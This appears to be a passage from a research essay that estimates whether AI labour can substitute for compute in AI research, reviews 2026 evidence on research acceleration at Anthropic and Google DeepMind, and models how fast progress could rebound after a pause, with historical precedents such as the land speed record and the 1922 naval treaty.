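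Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Most come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but not to expect a higher ρ, since the formula could be wrong in either direction.

Davidson has better reasons for expecting a higher one. Estimates over longer periods usually show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that a business can't make much use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invents methods that suit them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make that adjustment in days or weeks. He also says that, in principle, enough of them could replace an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't propose this as a practical method, and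 it wouldn't save chips, because AI researchers run on chips and would need far more than the experiment would.

Economic estimates also count workers without accounting for how smart or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The survey is tiny, but the quality of workers plausibly matters much more in research than in a factory.

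Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

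This is probably his best evidence, although the number of researchers grew over the same decade and could have hidden the effect. Some of the most important algorithms also save much more compute in large models than in small ones, so small experiments can be misleading. Davidson argues more broadly that AI can be improved in many ways, including through better-designed experiments and better software around existing models. The compute objection succeeds only if compute limits all of them.

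Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because AI researchers could do so many things to make better use of the chips. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. A sceptic could accept that the ceiling is low, and Davidson acknowledges that this position is viable.

His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. By the formula, it matters sooner, since with a thousand times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if ρ = 0 but 10 times as fast if ρ = −0.2.

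Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year, without more hardware. If algorithms now become 3 times as efficient each year (0.48 orders of magnitude), they would have to improve about 10.5 times as fast to reach that. With equal weights on research labour and compute, no amount of labour is enough if ρ is below about −0.3. It takes roughly a thousand times today's research labour if ρ is −0.2, and about 110 times if ρ is 0. If algorithms are instead becoming 10 times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, it takes about 55 times today's labour if ρ is −0.2 and 25 times if ρ is 0. If ideas become harder to find during the year, all of these labour requirements would be higher.

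### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can replace researchers with compute should respond to this change by using much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly respond. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ as the slope of the line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute.

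The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, with equal weights on the two and compute held fixed, 100 times the labour would make research about 35 times as fast.

They also tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. They measured this number as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to experiments, which suggests that experiments were hard to do without. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without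 extra experiments.

So the same companies' purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They observe that if the first were correct, including training compute in the estimate shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. But the data for the first version are better.

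The data are thin for both versions, with 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ, but differences in it between companies or years could. The assumption weakens the second version most, because a fixed ratio means that every company could always run the same number of large experiments. That version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is much less impressive given that the research figures are just the training figures divided by three.

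The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, an explosion is impossible in their model unless φ exceeds 1. In practice the difference might not matter for a long time, because a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's speed.

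The study also ends just as AI began to contribute to research. It measures how companies traded off human researchers against chips, and AI systems doing research may use chips quite differently. For example, they might be better than people at predicting the result of a large experiment from a small one.

### Anthropic in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough research to allow a more direct test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of an AI company so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

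The finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is based on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single step up at one model, Mythos, and no other change in the rate.

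Anthropic's own figures were similar. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate only just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

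Readers can't check much of the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

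Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing likely to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, along with METR's reasons for crediting most of the current speed to AI. The bottleneck analysis bears directly on whether compute is a bottleneck.

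### How much labour a doubling implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not account for the whole acceleration.

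She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that ρ is 0. Speed then grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

Ryan Greenblatt's figures are compatible with Cotra's. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated that employees who worked 4 times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By the same relationship, doubling the pace of progress would require employees to work about 5.6 times as fast. But he didn't believe the fourfold figure, and guessed that the real gain at the time was only a factor of about 1.55. Employees' reports of their own productivity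 are not very reliable, so their agreement with Cotra's estimate is only weak support for it.

Her result would look much the same if compute were harder to replace. With research compute fixed and equal weights, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labour if ρ is 0, about 12 times if it is −0.2 and about 22 times if it is −0.4. A tripling is inconsistent only with the strictest limits, such as ρ = −1, where the speed can never more than double. The acceleration at Anthropic is too small to show whether the maximum speed-up is about 6 times (ρ = −0.4), 32 times (ρ = −0.2) or unlimited (ρ = 0).

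Anthropic's research compute was not fixed either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company can also speed up by using more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and multiplying that by 55% reduces the share due to AI itself to 44%.

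Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, without measuring how much research compute the company added. When chips are scarce, each additional one costs more or has to be diverted from serving paying customers, so Anthropic may have added less than the calculation assumes. Growth in compute also contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Anthropic's total spending on compute rose unusually fast in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase went to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how the company allocates compute, which would help settle this.

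### Google DeepMind's conflicting statements

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had been rising steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

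This counts against the view that a shortage of compute stops AI labour from speeding up research. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips. If experiments were the main bottleneck, Google should have been better able than Anthropic to turn AI labour into progress, although many of its chips do other work. The 88% figure suggests the human bottleneck in Tadepalli's earlier model, because writing code had become easy but people still had to do part of nearly every job. However, the explanation for Gemini 4 Argon shows that Google thought more compute still helped.

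The company's message changed a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International. The situation may have changed over those weeks, but both statements could also be true of the same period, because AI might help a company release models more often without raising the long-run trend in what they can do. Neither statement is precise enough to give a value for ρ.

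### Abrupt progress with and without a pause

If compute is hard to replace, the supply of chips keeps progress fairly gradual. If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited AI labour could make algorithms improve at most 5.7 times as fast as today. Using the earlier figures, that is 2.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.3 including the growth in training runs. The combined rate would be about three times today's, which roughly matches METR's threshold for rapid acceleration, though the growing difficulty of research would lower it. Beyond that, research could speed up only as fast as companies built data centres and filled them with chips.

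If labour can easily replace compute, progress could become abrupt even while every chip in the world is in use. AI systems doing research would improve the software, and better software would supply more and better AI researchers. If ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly, this could produce five orders of magnitude of progress in a year, which would have taken four or five years at the old rate. Continuing AI development to avoid an overhang would not prevent this, and would probably bring it sooner.

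The same uncertainty affects what a stockpile of chips would do after a pause. Suppose a company resumes research with 4 times as many chips and a thousand times today's research labour. If ρ is −0.4, the extra chips make its research about 3.6 times as fast as it would be without them. If ρ is 0.5, they make it only about 6% faster, because the abundant AI labour can largely substitute for chips. The overhang argument against a pause is therefore strongest when chips are hard to replace and AI labour is abundant.

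AI labour is not yet that abundant, and a pause on capabilities would stop it from improving. With 10 times today's labour and ρ at −0.4, the extra chips would make research about 2.5 times as fast.

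## How unused capacity would build up in a pause and how fast it could be used

A company can end a pause with four times as many chips only if manufacturers kept making them while research was paused. It also needs staff, money, ideas and time to turn those chips into a better model. How abrupt progress would be after a pause therefore depends on how much unused capacity builds up and how long developers take to use it.

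### Catching up and resuming

In his essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers quickly return to it, making up the two years of progress that a two-year pause held back. In the other, developers resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so everything happens two years late. He thought the truth was somewhere in between, but did not know where. A leading company that paused alone would regain its lead under the first model but lose it under the second.

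He suggested imagining a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute is most of what matters, and developers with enough chips could catch up almost completely. But the result would probably have been much worse. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same compute would have been about 240 times less effective in 2018.

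A pause would also interrupt several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models speed up research, earn revenue that pays for the next model, attract investors and staff, and produce data on how people use them. After a pause, developers would have missed these benefits and the experience of doing ever larger training runs. Progress can also slow itself, because frightening new abilities can lead governments or the public to hold AI back. On balance, Stein-Perlman thought these effects made a full return to the curve even less realistic. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly expected progress to catch up gradually and only in part.

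Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out an intermediate case mathematically. The model covers the 18 months that a laboratory at full speed would need to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, whether or not it pauses, and its research speeds up with the square root of the compute it uses. After a twelve-month pause it therefore has four times the compute and works twice as fast. If the laboratory pauses for P years at the very start, a milestone due t years from the start moves to a new date:

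2^(new date) = 2^t + 2^P − 1

With a one-year pause, the first milestone comes twelve months late. A milestone due after six months comes about nine months late, one due after a year comes seven months late, and the last comes five months late. After a two-year pause, the laboratory would make eighteen months of progress in about six and a half months and reach the last milestone about a year late. Progress moves gradually back towards the old curve. But the model assumes that chips accumulate at the full rate throughout the pause and that the laboratory loses no staff or skill.

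Developers can make up almost all the lost time if a pause is short and stops only one kind of work. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they suspected their model slightly understated the delay.

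### A rough formula for the recovery

The following formula is only an illustration, but it makes the disagreement easier to see. All the quantities are in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

growth during recovery = normal growth + overhang ÷ time to use it up

This example again assumes normal growth of 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. (Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or 1.0.) If a pause lasts two years and every input keeps growing at its usual rate, the overhang is 2 × 1.08 = 2.16 orders of magnitude. If developers then use up the overhang in six months, growth during the recovery is 1.08 + 2.16 ÷ 0.5 = 5.4 orders of magnitude a year, or five times the normal rate.

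If compute grows at half its usual logarithmic rate during the pause and algorithms improve at a third of theirs, the overhang builds up at 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 a year and reaches 0.92 after two years. If the recovery also takes two years, growth rises from its usual 1.08 a year to 1.08 + 0.46, or about 1.5. That increase would be noticeable but hardly explosive.

Dividing the formula by normal growth gives

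speed compared with normal = 1 + share × (length of pause ÷ length of recovery)

where "share" is the fraction of normal growth that continued, unused, during the pause. The normal rate has dropped out, which is convenient because estimates of it differ so much. A pause leads to progress more than three times as fast as normal, METR's threshold for rapid acceleration, only if the share times the length of the pause is more than twice the length of the recovery.

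These are the growth rates after a two-year pause, in orders of magnitude a year:

| What continues during the pause | Recovery in 6 months | Recovery in 1 year | Recovery in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the usual rate | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Compute at the usual rate, no progress in algorithms | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Compute at half the rate, algorithms at a third | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
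| Compute at half the rate, no progress in algorithms | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Only the top two figures in the six-month column pass METR's threshold. Developers catch up completely only in the top row. In the third row, they end up about 14 months behind where they would have been without the pause, however quickly they use the overhang.

The formula gives an average, so it could hide a large jump in the first few months. It also assumes that new chips and ideas arrive at the normal rate from the day the pause ends, which is probably too optimistic.

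### Whether chips would keep accumulating

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which RobertM wrote in 2023 and published on LessWrong in 2024, disputes the assumption that inputs would keep growing during a pause. He argued that progress needs hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including tools for large training runs and enough very able people in one place. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these. Chip designers would invest less, factories would expand less, and fewer people would enter the field.

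He added that much of this work has to happen in order. A factory must be built before it can make chips, and a training run must finish before anyone can learn from it. Using up the overhang might therefore take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. RobertM said he would be much less surprised by a sharp jump if a pause held back only one input while everything else kept growing.

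He took the chip shortage of the time as very strong evidence for his view. He reasoned that if manufacturers expanded cautiously during a boom, they would surely be more cautious after losing their biggest customers. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage, that a pause would give supply time to catch up. Others replied that there is a limit to how fast factories can expand, and that Nvidia had reason to keep supply short because it had little competition.

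The surge in chip sales during 2023 doesn't fit RobertM's reading very well, since suppliers were less cautious than he thought. But it came from a jump in spending, which supports his broader point that chip production depends on demand.

If demand for chips fell, supply would take time to respond. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two years, and building a new factory four to five. Projects already under way would therefore keep adding chips for much of a two-year pause. If customers stopped ordering new capacity during the pause, the shortfall would come later, perhaps just as developers resumed work. A short pause could then leave a large stock of chips that grew only slowly afterwards, which would make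 the recovery less abrupt than the formula implies.

Demand for chips would also continue. A commenter under RobertM's essay pointed out that the use of existing models would keep growing during a pause on large training runs, and another expected demand from robotics. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way to impose a pause, which is to make AI companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The companies would keep earning revenue and have a reason to keep their chips running.

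Such a rule would suddenly give customers much more capacity. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so moving all of it to customers would double what it could sell. If demand kept growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the rates estimated for 2026, customers would absorb the extra capacity in about eight months. Demand growth might well slow, though, because part of it comes from better models.

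The slower example assumes that the growth of the chip stock halves, which would require a large fall in sales. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling each year, a stock of 1 becomes 9 after two years, which takes sales of 8 (ignoring chips that owners retire). At half the logarithmic rate, the stock becomes 3 with sales of only 2, so sales would be 75% lower. If sales fell by half instead, the stock would still grow fivefold, at about 73% of its usual logarithmic rate. The slower example is therefore rather generous to supporters of a pause, at least for a pause of two years.

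### Whether money, people and ideas would leave

Revenue from existing models could pay for much of the growth in chips. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice what it spent on compute. But if the best models stopped improving, other developers would catch up and the leading companies would be selling much the same product as everyone else, so prices would probably fall. Lower prices would hurt the leaders' finances more than they would reduce total chip use, since cheaper models attract more customers.

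A pause might even attract some investors. One of RobertM's critics argued that it would shrink the effective lead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so new companies could catch up with what the leaders already knew and prepare to race them once the pause ended. RobertM had asked an earlier critic whether large AI companies would keep increasing their spending exponentially through a ten-year pause. That seems very unlikely, but it is much easier to imagine over one or two years with a known end date, and existing contracts would oblige companies to pay for much of the capacity anyway.

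The same probably goes for talent. One commenter thought a pause would keep many people out of the field only if it lasted five years or more and people expected it to go on even longer. Researchers already in the field might leave sooner. Stein-Perlman listed attracting talent and keeping researchers from quitting among the benefits a company gets from making progress. An experienced team that breaks up can take a long time to rebuild, even if plenty of people are available.

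How much algorithms would improve during a pause depends on whether researchers could still run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress that matters. If progress were proportional to that compute, cutting it by two thirds would slow algorithmic progress to a third of its usual rate, as in the slower example. The slowdown would be milder if a pause stopped only the growth of training runs. Patel and Han measured an improvement of about 1.57-fold a year with compute held fixed, which is 41% of a threefold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale.

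Researchers who could no longer do large training runs might put more effort into algorithms. Stein-Perlman doubted that this would help much, because he thought research staff could not easily switch to algorithmic work and that money was not what limited it. The AI Futures Project expects that even under a strict pause, people would keep making models cheaper to run, and it warns that companies might generate training data for later use.

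Stockpiled data could make the end of a pause considerably more abrupt. In 2025, a shortage of practice problems kept developers from using their spare compute all at once. Unlike chips, practice problems don't require factories, and companies could keep paying people to write them during a pause even if they couldn't yet train on them. After the pause, developers might have both the chips and several years' worth of new problems.

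### How long it would take to use the chips

After a pause, a company could in principle start a much larger training run within weeks, because the chips would already be installed in working data centres. But if all its compute had gone to customers during the pause, each chip it moved back to research would reduce the revenue it had come to depend on. It might therefore wait for new chips to supply much of the increase, and these arrive gradually.

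The length of the training run sets another limit. In the earlier example, a company's chips could support runs four times as large each year, so after two years it could do a run 16 times as large as its last. It could get there in one step or in two fourfold steps. If each step took three months of training and three months of testing, two steps would take a year. One step would take six months, but the company would be relying on methods nobody had tried at close to that size.

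Developers in a close race might take the risk of skipping intermediate runs. If the rules allowed small experiments, they could also use the pause to test their methods and use scaling laws to predict how those methods would behave at larger sizes. This would not fully replace the experience of intermediate runs, but a recovery as short as six months would then be possible for the part of the overhang made up of existing chips.

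New spending would probably take longer. Epoch AI expects investors to increase compute in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the result. So money that built up during a pause would not all be spent on chips at once.

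People can shorten these delays when they are in a hurry. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030 but now expects it by January 2028. After a two-year pause, about one year seems a reasonable central guess for how long recovery would take, and progress during that year would be roughly two to three times as fast as normal. Recovering in six months would require developers to skip stages and turn customers away.

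### The 32,000-fold estimate

A commenter under RobertM's essay estimated that after a three-year pause a company could do a training run equivalent to one with 32,000 times as much compute as before. The commenter argued that Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as its predecessor at running models, so three more generations in three years would let a dollar buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. The commenter added at least another factor of 64 for algorithms, which had improved faster than hardware. Spending on the largest runs had been tripling each year, so even doubling each year would add a factor of 8, for a total of 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768.

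The 64-fold factor for hardware is far too large. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023, which gives 3.3 over three years. At that rate, a 64-fold improvement would take about ten years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a slower rate of about 1.3 a year, which gives 2.2 over three years. One good generation of graphics cards was a poor basis for the estimate, particularly since a new generation does not come out every year.

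The factor for spending is low by comparison. Spending per day of training has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold over three years, though companies probably would not keep that up while they could not do large runs. Algorithms would improve 27-fold over three years at the threefold yearly rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also uses. The last column of this table uses the slower assumptions from before, in which compute grows at half its logarithmic rate and algorithms improve at a third of theirs.

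| Factor over three years | Forum estimate | Measured rates | Slowed by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Spending | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 32,768 | about 1,400 | about 22 |

The forum estimate is about 23 times what the measured rates imply, almost entirely because of its hardware figure. Its factor of 32,768 is 4.5 orders of magnitude, or more than four years of normal growth at 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. This implies that a three-year pause would leave AI more than a year ahead of where it would have been without one, which could happen only if the pause made the inputs grow faster than usual.

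The estimate looks more plausible if algorithms improve more quickly. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, algorithms would contribute a factor of 1,000 over three years, bringing the total to about 50,000. But three years of uninterrupted progress would have produced the same gain, so the pause would have delayed it without increasing it. Epoch AI's guess also comes from a period in which training runs kept growing, so it probably overstates what researchers could achieve during a pause on large runs.

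If developers took a year to use up the overhang, a factor of 1,400 would mean growth of about 4.2 orders of magnitude during that year, almost four times the normal rate. A factor of 22 would mean about 2.4 orders of magnitude, a little over twice the normal rate. The commenter was right that either would be a large change, and that a pause on only the largest runs would let most other inputs grow. RobertM complained that the reply ignored his main argument, that all three factors depend on demand. The commenter later addressed demand for chips but said much less about people and research.

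### What spare chips would do once AI does the research

So far, companies have had to use their accumulated chips for a larger training run before the chips made much difference. The inference overhang would matter more directly once AI systems could do AI research by themselves, because a company could then use its whole stock of chips to run AI researchers almost at once.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how unused capacity could build up under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would pause software progress around 2030, just before AI could take over research, but keep building chips. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and by 2040 it would have grown by another factor of 100. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a software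 intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030 if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

Whether AI labour can replace compute matters less here than when the number of chips is fixed. In the earlier research formula, a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments, so it works ten times as fast whatever the value of ρ. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold gain is more cautious, and allows for duplicated work and for steps that have to happen in sequence. The square root in Gan's model gives a gain of only about threefold. With 100 times the chips, a year-long explosion would take about five weeks under Gan's model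 and about two under the AI Futures Project's estimate.

Even five weeks is very fast. The one-day figure is less believable, because it extends a rule about tenfold increases across four orders of magnitude. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available, and a training run that now takes months would have to fit into hours. But the argument does not depend on the one-day figure, because a great deal could go wrong in two weeks.

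More chips could also allow an explosion that a compute shortage would otherwise have prevented. With ρ at −0.4, for example, 100 times as many chips would raise the maximum speed of research from 5.7 to about 570 times today's speed. Forethought therefore worries most about a world in which, without the plan, compute bottlenecks would have kept progress gradual.

Unused algorithms could also accumulate during a pause, along with unused chips. Plan A would let companies keep researching algorithms as long as they published them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use all the forbidden techniques without having to discover them. As compute spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries would have enough of it to try this.

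*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a milder estimate of how much accumulated chips would speed up a country that breaks a pause. In its model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop advancing but keep adding chips. If the trailing country secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the other's level. If it restarted after two years, it would have 16 times as many chips but would still need 5.7 months. The time falls by only about half because the trailing country gets most of its early progress by copying the leader, which extra chips don't speed up in the model. A country that relied on its own research would gain more from the same chips.

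## What happened when other technologies were interrupted

Nobody has paused AI for several years and then resumed, so there is no direct evidence of how quickly progress would recover. Other technologies have stalled and started again. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for rebounds among them in two collections: AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technological progress, and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a product's cost and output over time. He examined several hundred graphs and found no good example of a rebound.

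### The search for a precedent

Heninger looked for a clear upward trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, also had to have caused the halt, and the rapid growth had to come from an input that had kept improving during the halt, as chips might during an AI pause.

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose fairly steadily between 1920 and 1939, then stopped when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work. Drivers set a new record in 1947, but large gains did not resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years.

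Even so, the land speed record never fully returned to its pre-war trend, and soon stalled again. The war explains only part of the gap, since it ended eighteen years before the surge. Heninger adds that few people had much reason to hurry. Even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

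Optical fibre is a closer match, because its capacity rose, stalled, and then grew quickly back to the old trend, where it stayed for at least another decade. But the stall came from the technology itself. Fibre improved in generations, and most of them needed one big change in design. The step from the third to the fourth needed three changes at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators improved in three waves between 1930 and 2010, as builders got what they could from one design and moved on to the next. Neither case resembles a government stopping a technology that could have kept improving.

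Heninger concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang when something outside them causes a halt. That may be right, but "none in several hundred graphs" overstates the evidence, because he does not say how many of the graphs contain such a halt. If only a few do, one partial rebound among them is not a low rate. He also searched mainly by the shape of the graphs, so he could easily have missed halts followed by ordinary growth, which would have supported his conclusion.

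### What happened after bans

Prohibition is a rare case of a national ban that ended completely. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while American industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger thought an overhang might have developed, but he could not find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, though, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

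The halt to recombinant DNA research ended sooner. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary stop to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, although the Academy had no power to enforce this. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators later relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

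Heninger expects most bans to end like this, if they end at all. The people who won a temporary ban will still be there when it is due to expire, and the industry that opposed it will probably have less money and influence. He cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that narrowly passed or failed in state referendums. The chance that such a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then stayed there.

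Nuclear power is an example of an industry that shrank rather than paused. American reactors became cheaper to build during the 1960s, then far more expensive as safety rules tightened. Advocates say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Heninger points out that a full return to the old trend would make reactors about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects.

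The millionfold figure is a little unfair, because he fitted the trend to only four years of data, and no change in the rules would make steel and concrete free. But the example is still useful, because companies learn to build reactors cheaply by building them, and they lose some of that skill when construction slows. A commenter on the study expected that an American nuclear industry freed from these rules would grow slowly at first, while it rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster later. AI developers might lose some of their skill in the same way during a long pause, even if they kept their chips.

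### The naval treaty

A commenter on Heninger's study suggested a much better candidate, the major powers' 1922 Washington naval treaty, which largely stopped the construction of new battleships and lapsed in 1936. The United States then built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers during the Second World War. Most of the carriers were small escort ships, and if each of those counts as 0.3 of a full-sized carrier, wartime construction came to 8.4 times the country's initial carrier strength.

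Aircraft were the input that had kept improving. Between the wars, designers moved from biplanes to monoplanes with much more powerful engines, and pilots learned to take off from ships and land on them. Each new carrier was therefore a far better weapon than the same hull would have been in 1922. To do more within the limits, American designers found technical improvements that saved weight, much as DeepSeek found ways to train a strong model under export controls. Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

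To check this example, Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and possibly Italy, but not for the other great powers. Bean, who writes the naval history blog Naval Gazing, then convinced him that the figures were unreliable. They mix warships with support ships and active ships with those in reserve, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. No data for the period seems to be accurate even to within a factor of two.

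Better data might not have settled the question, because the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country decides to spend on it. Another commenter argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. If there had been neither the treaty nor the war, it would not have had more than thirty full-sized carriers in 1945.

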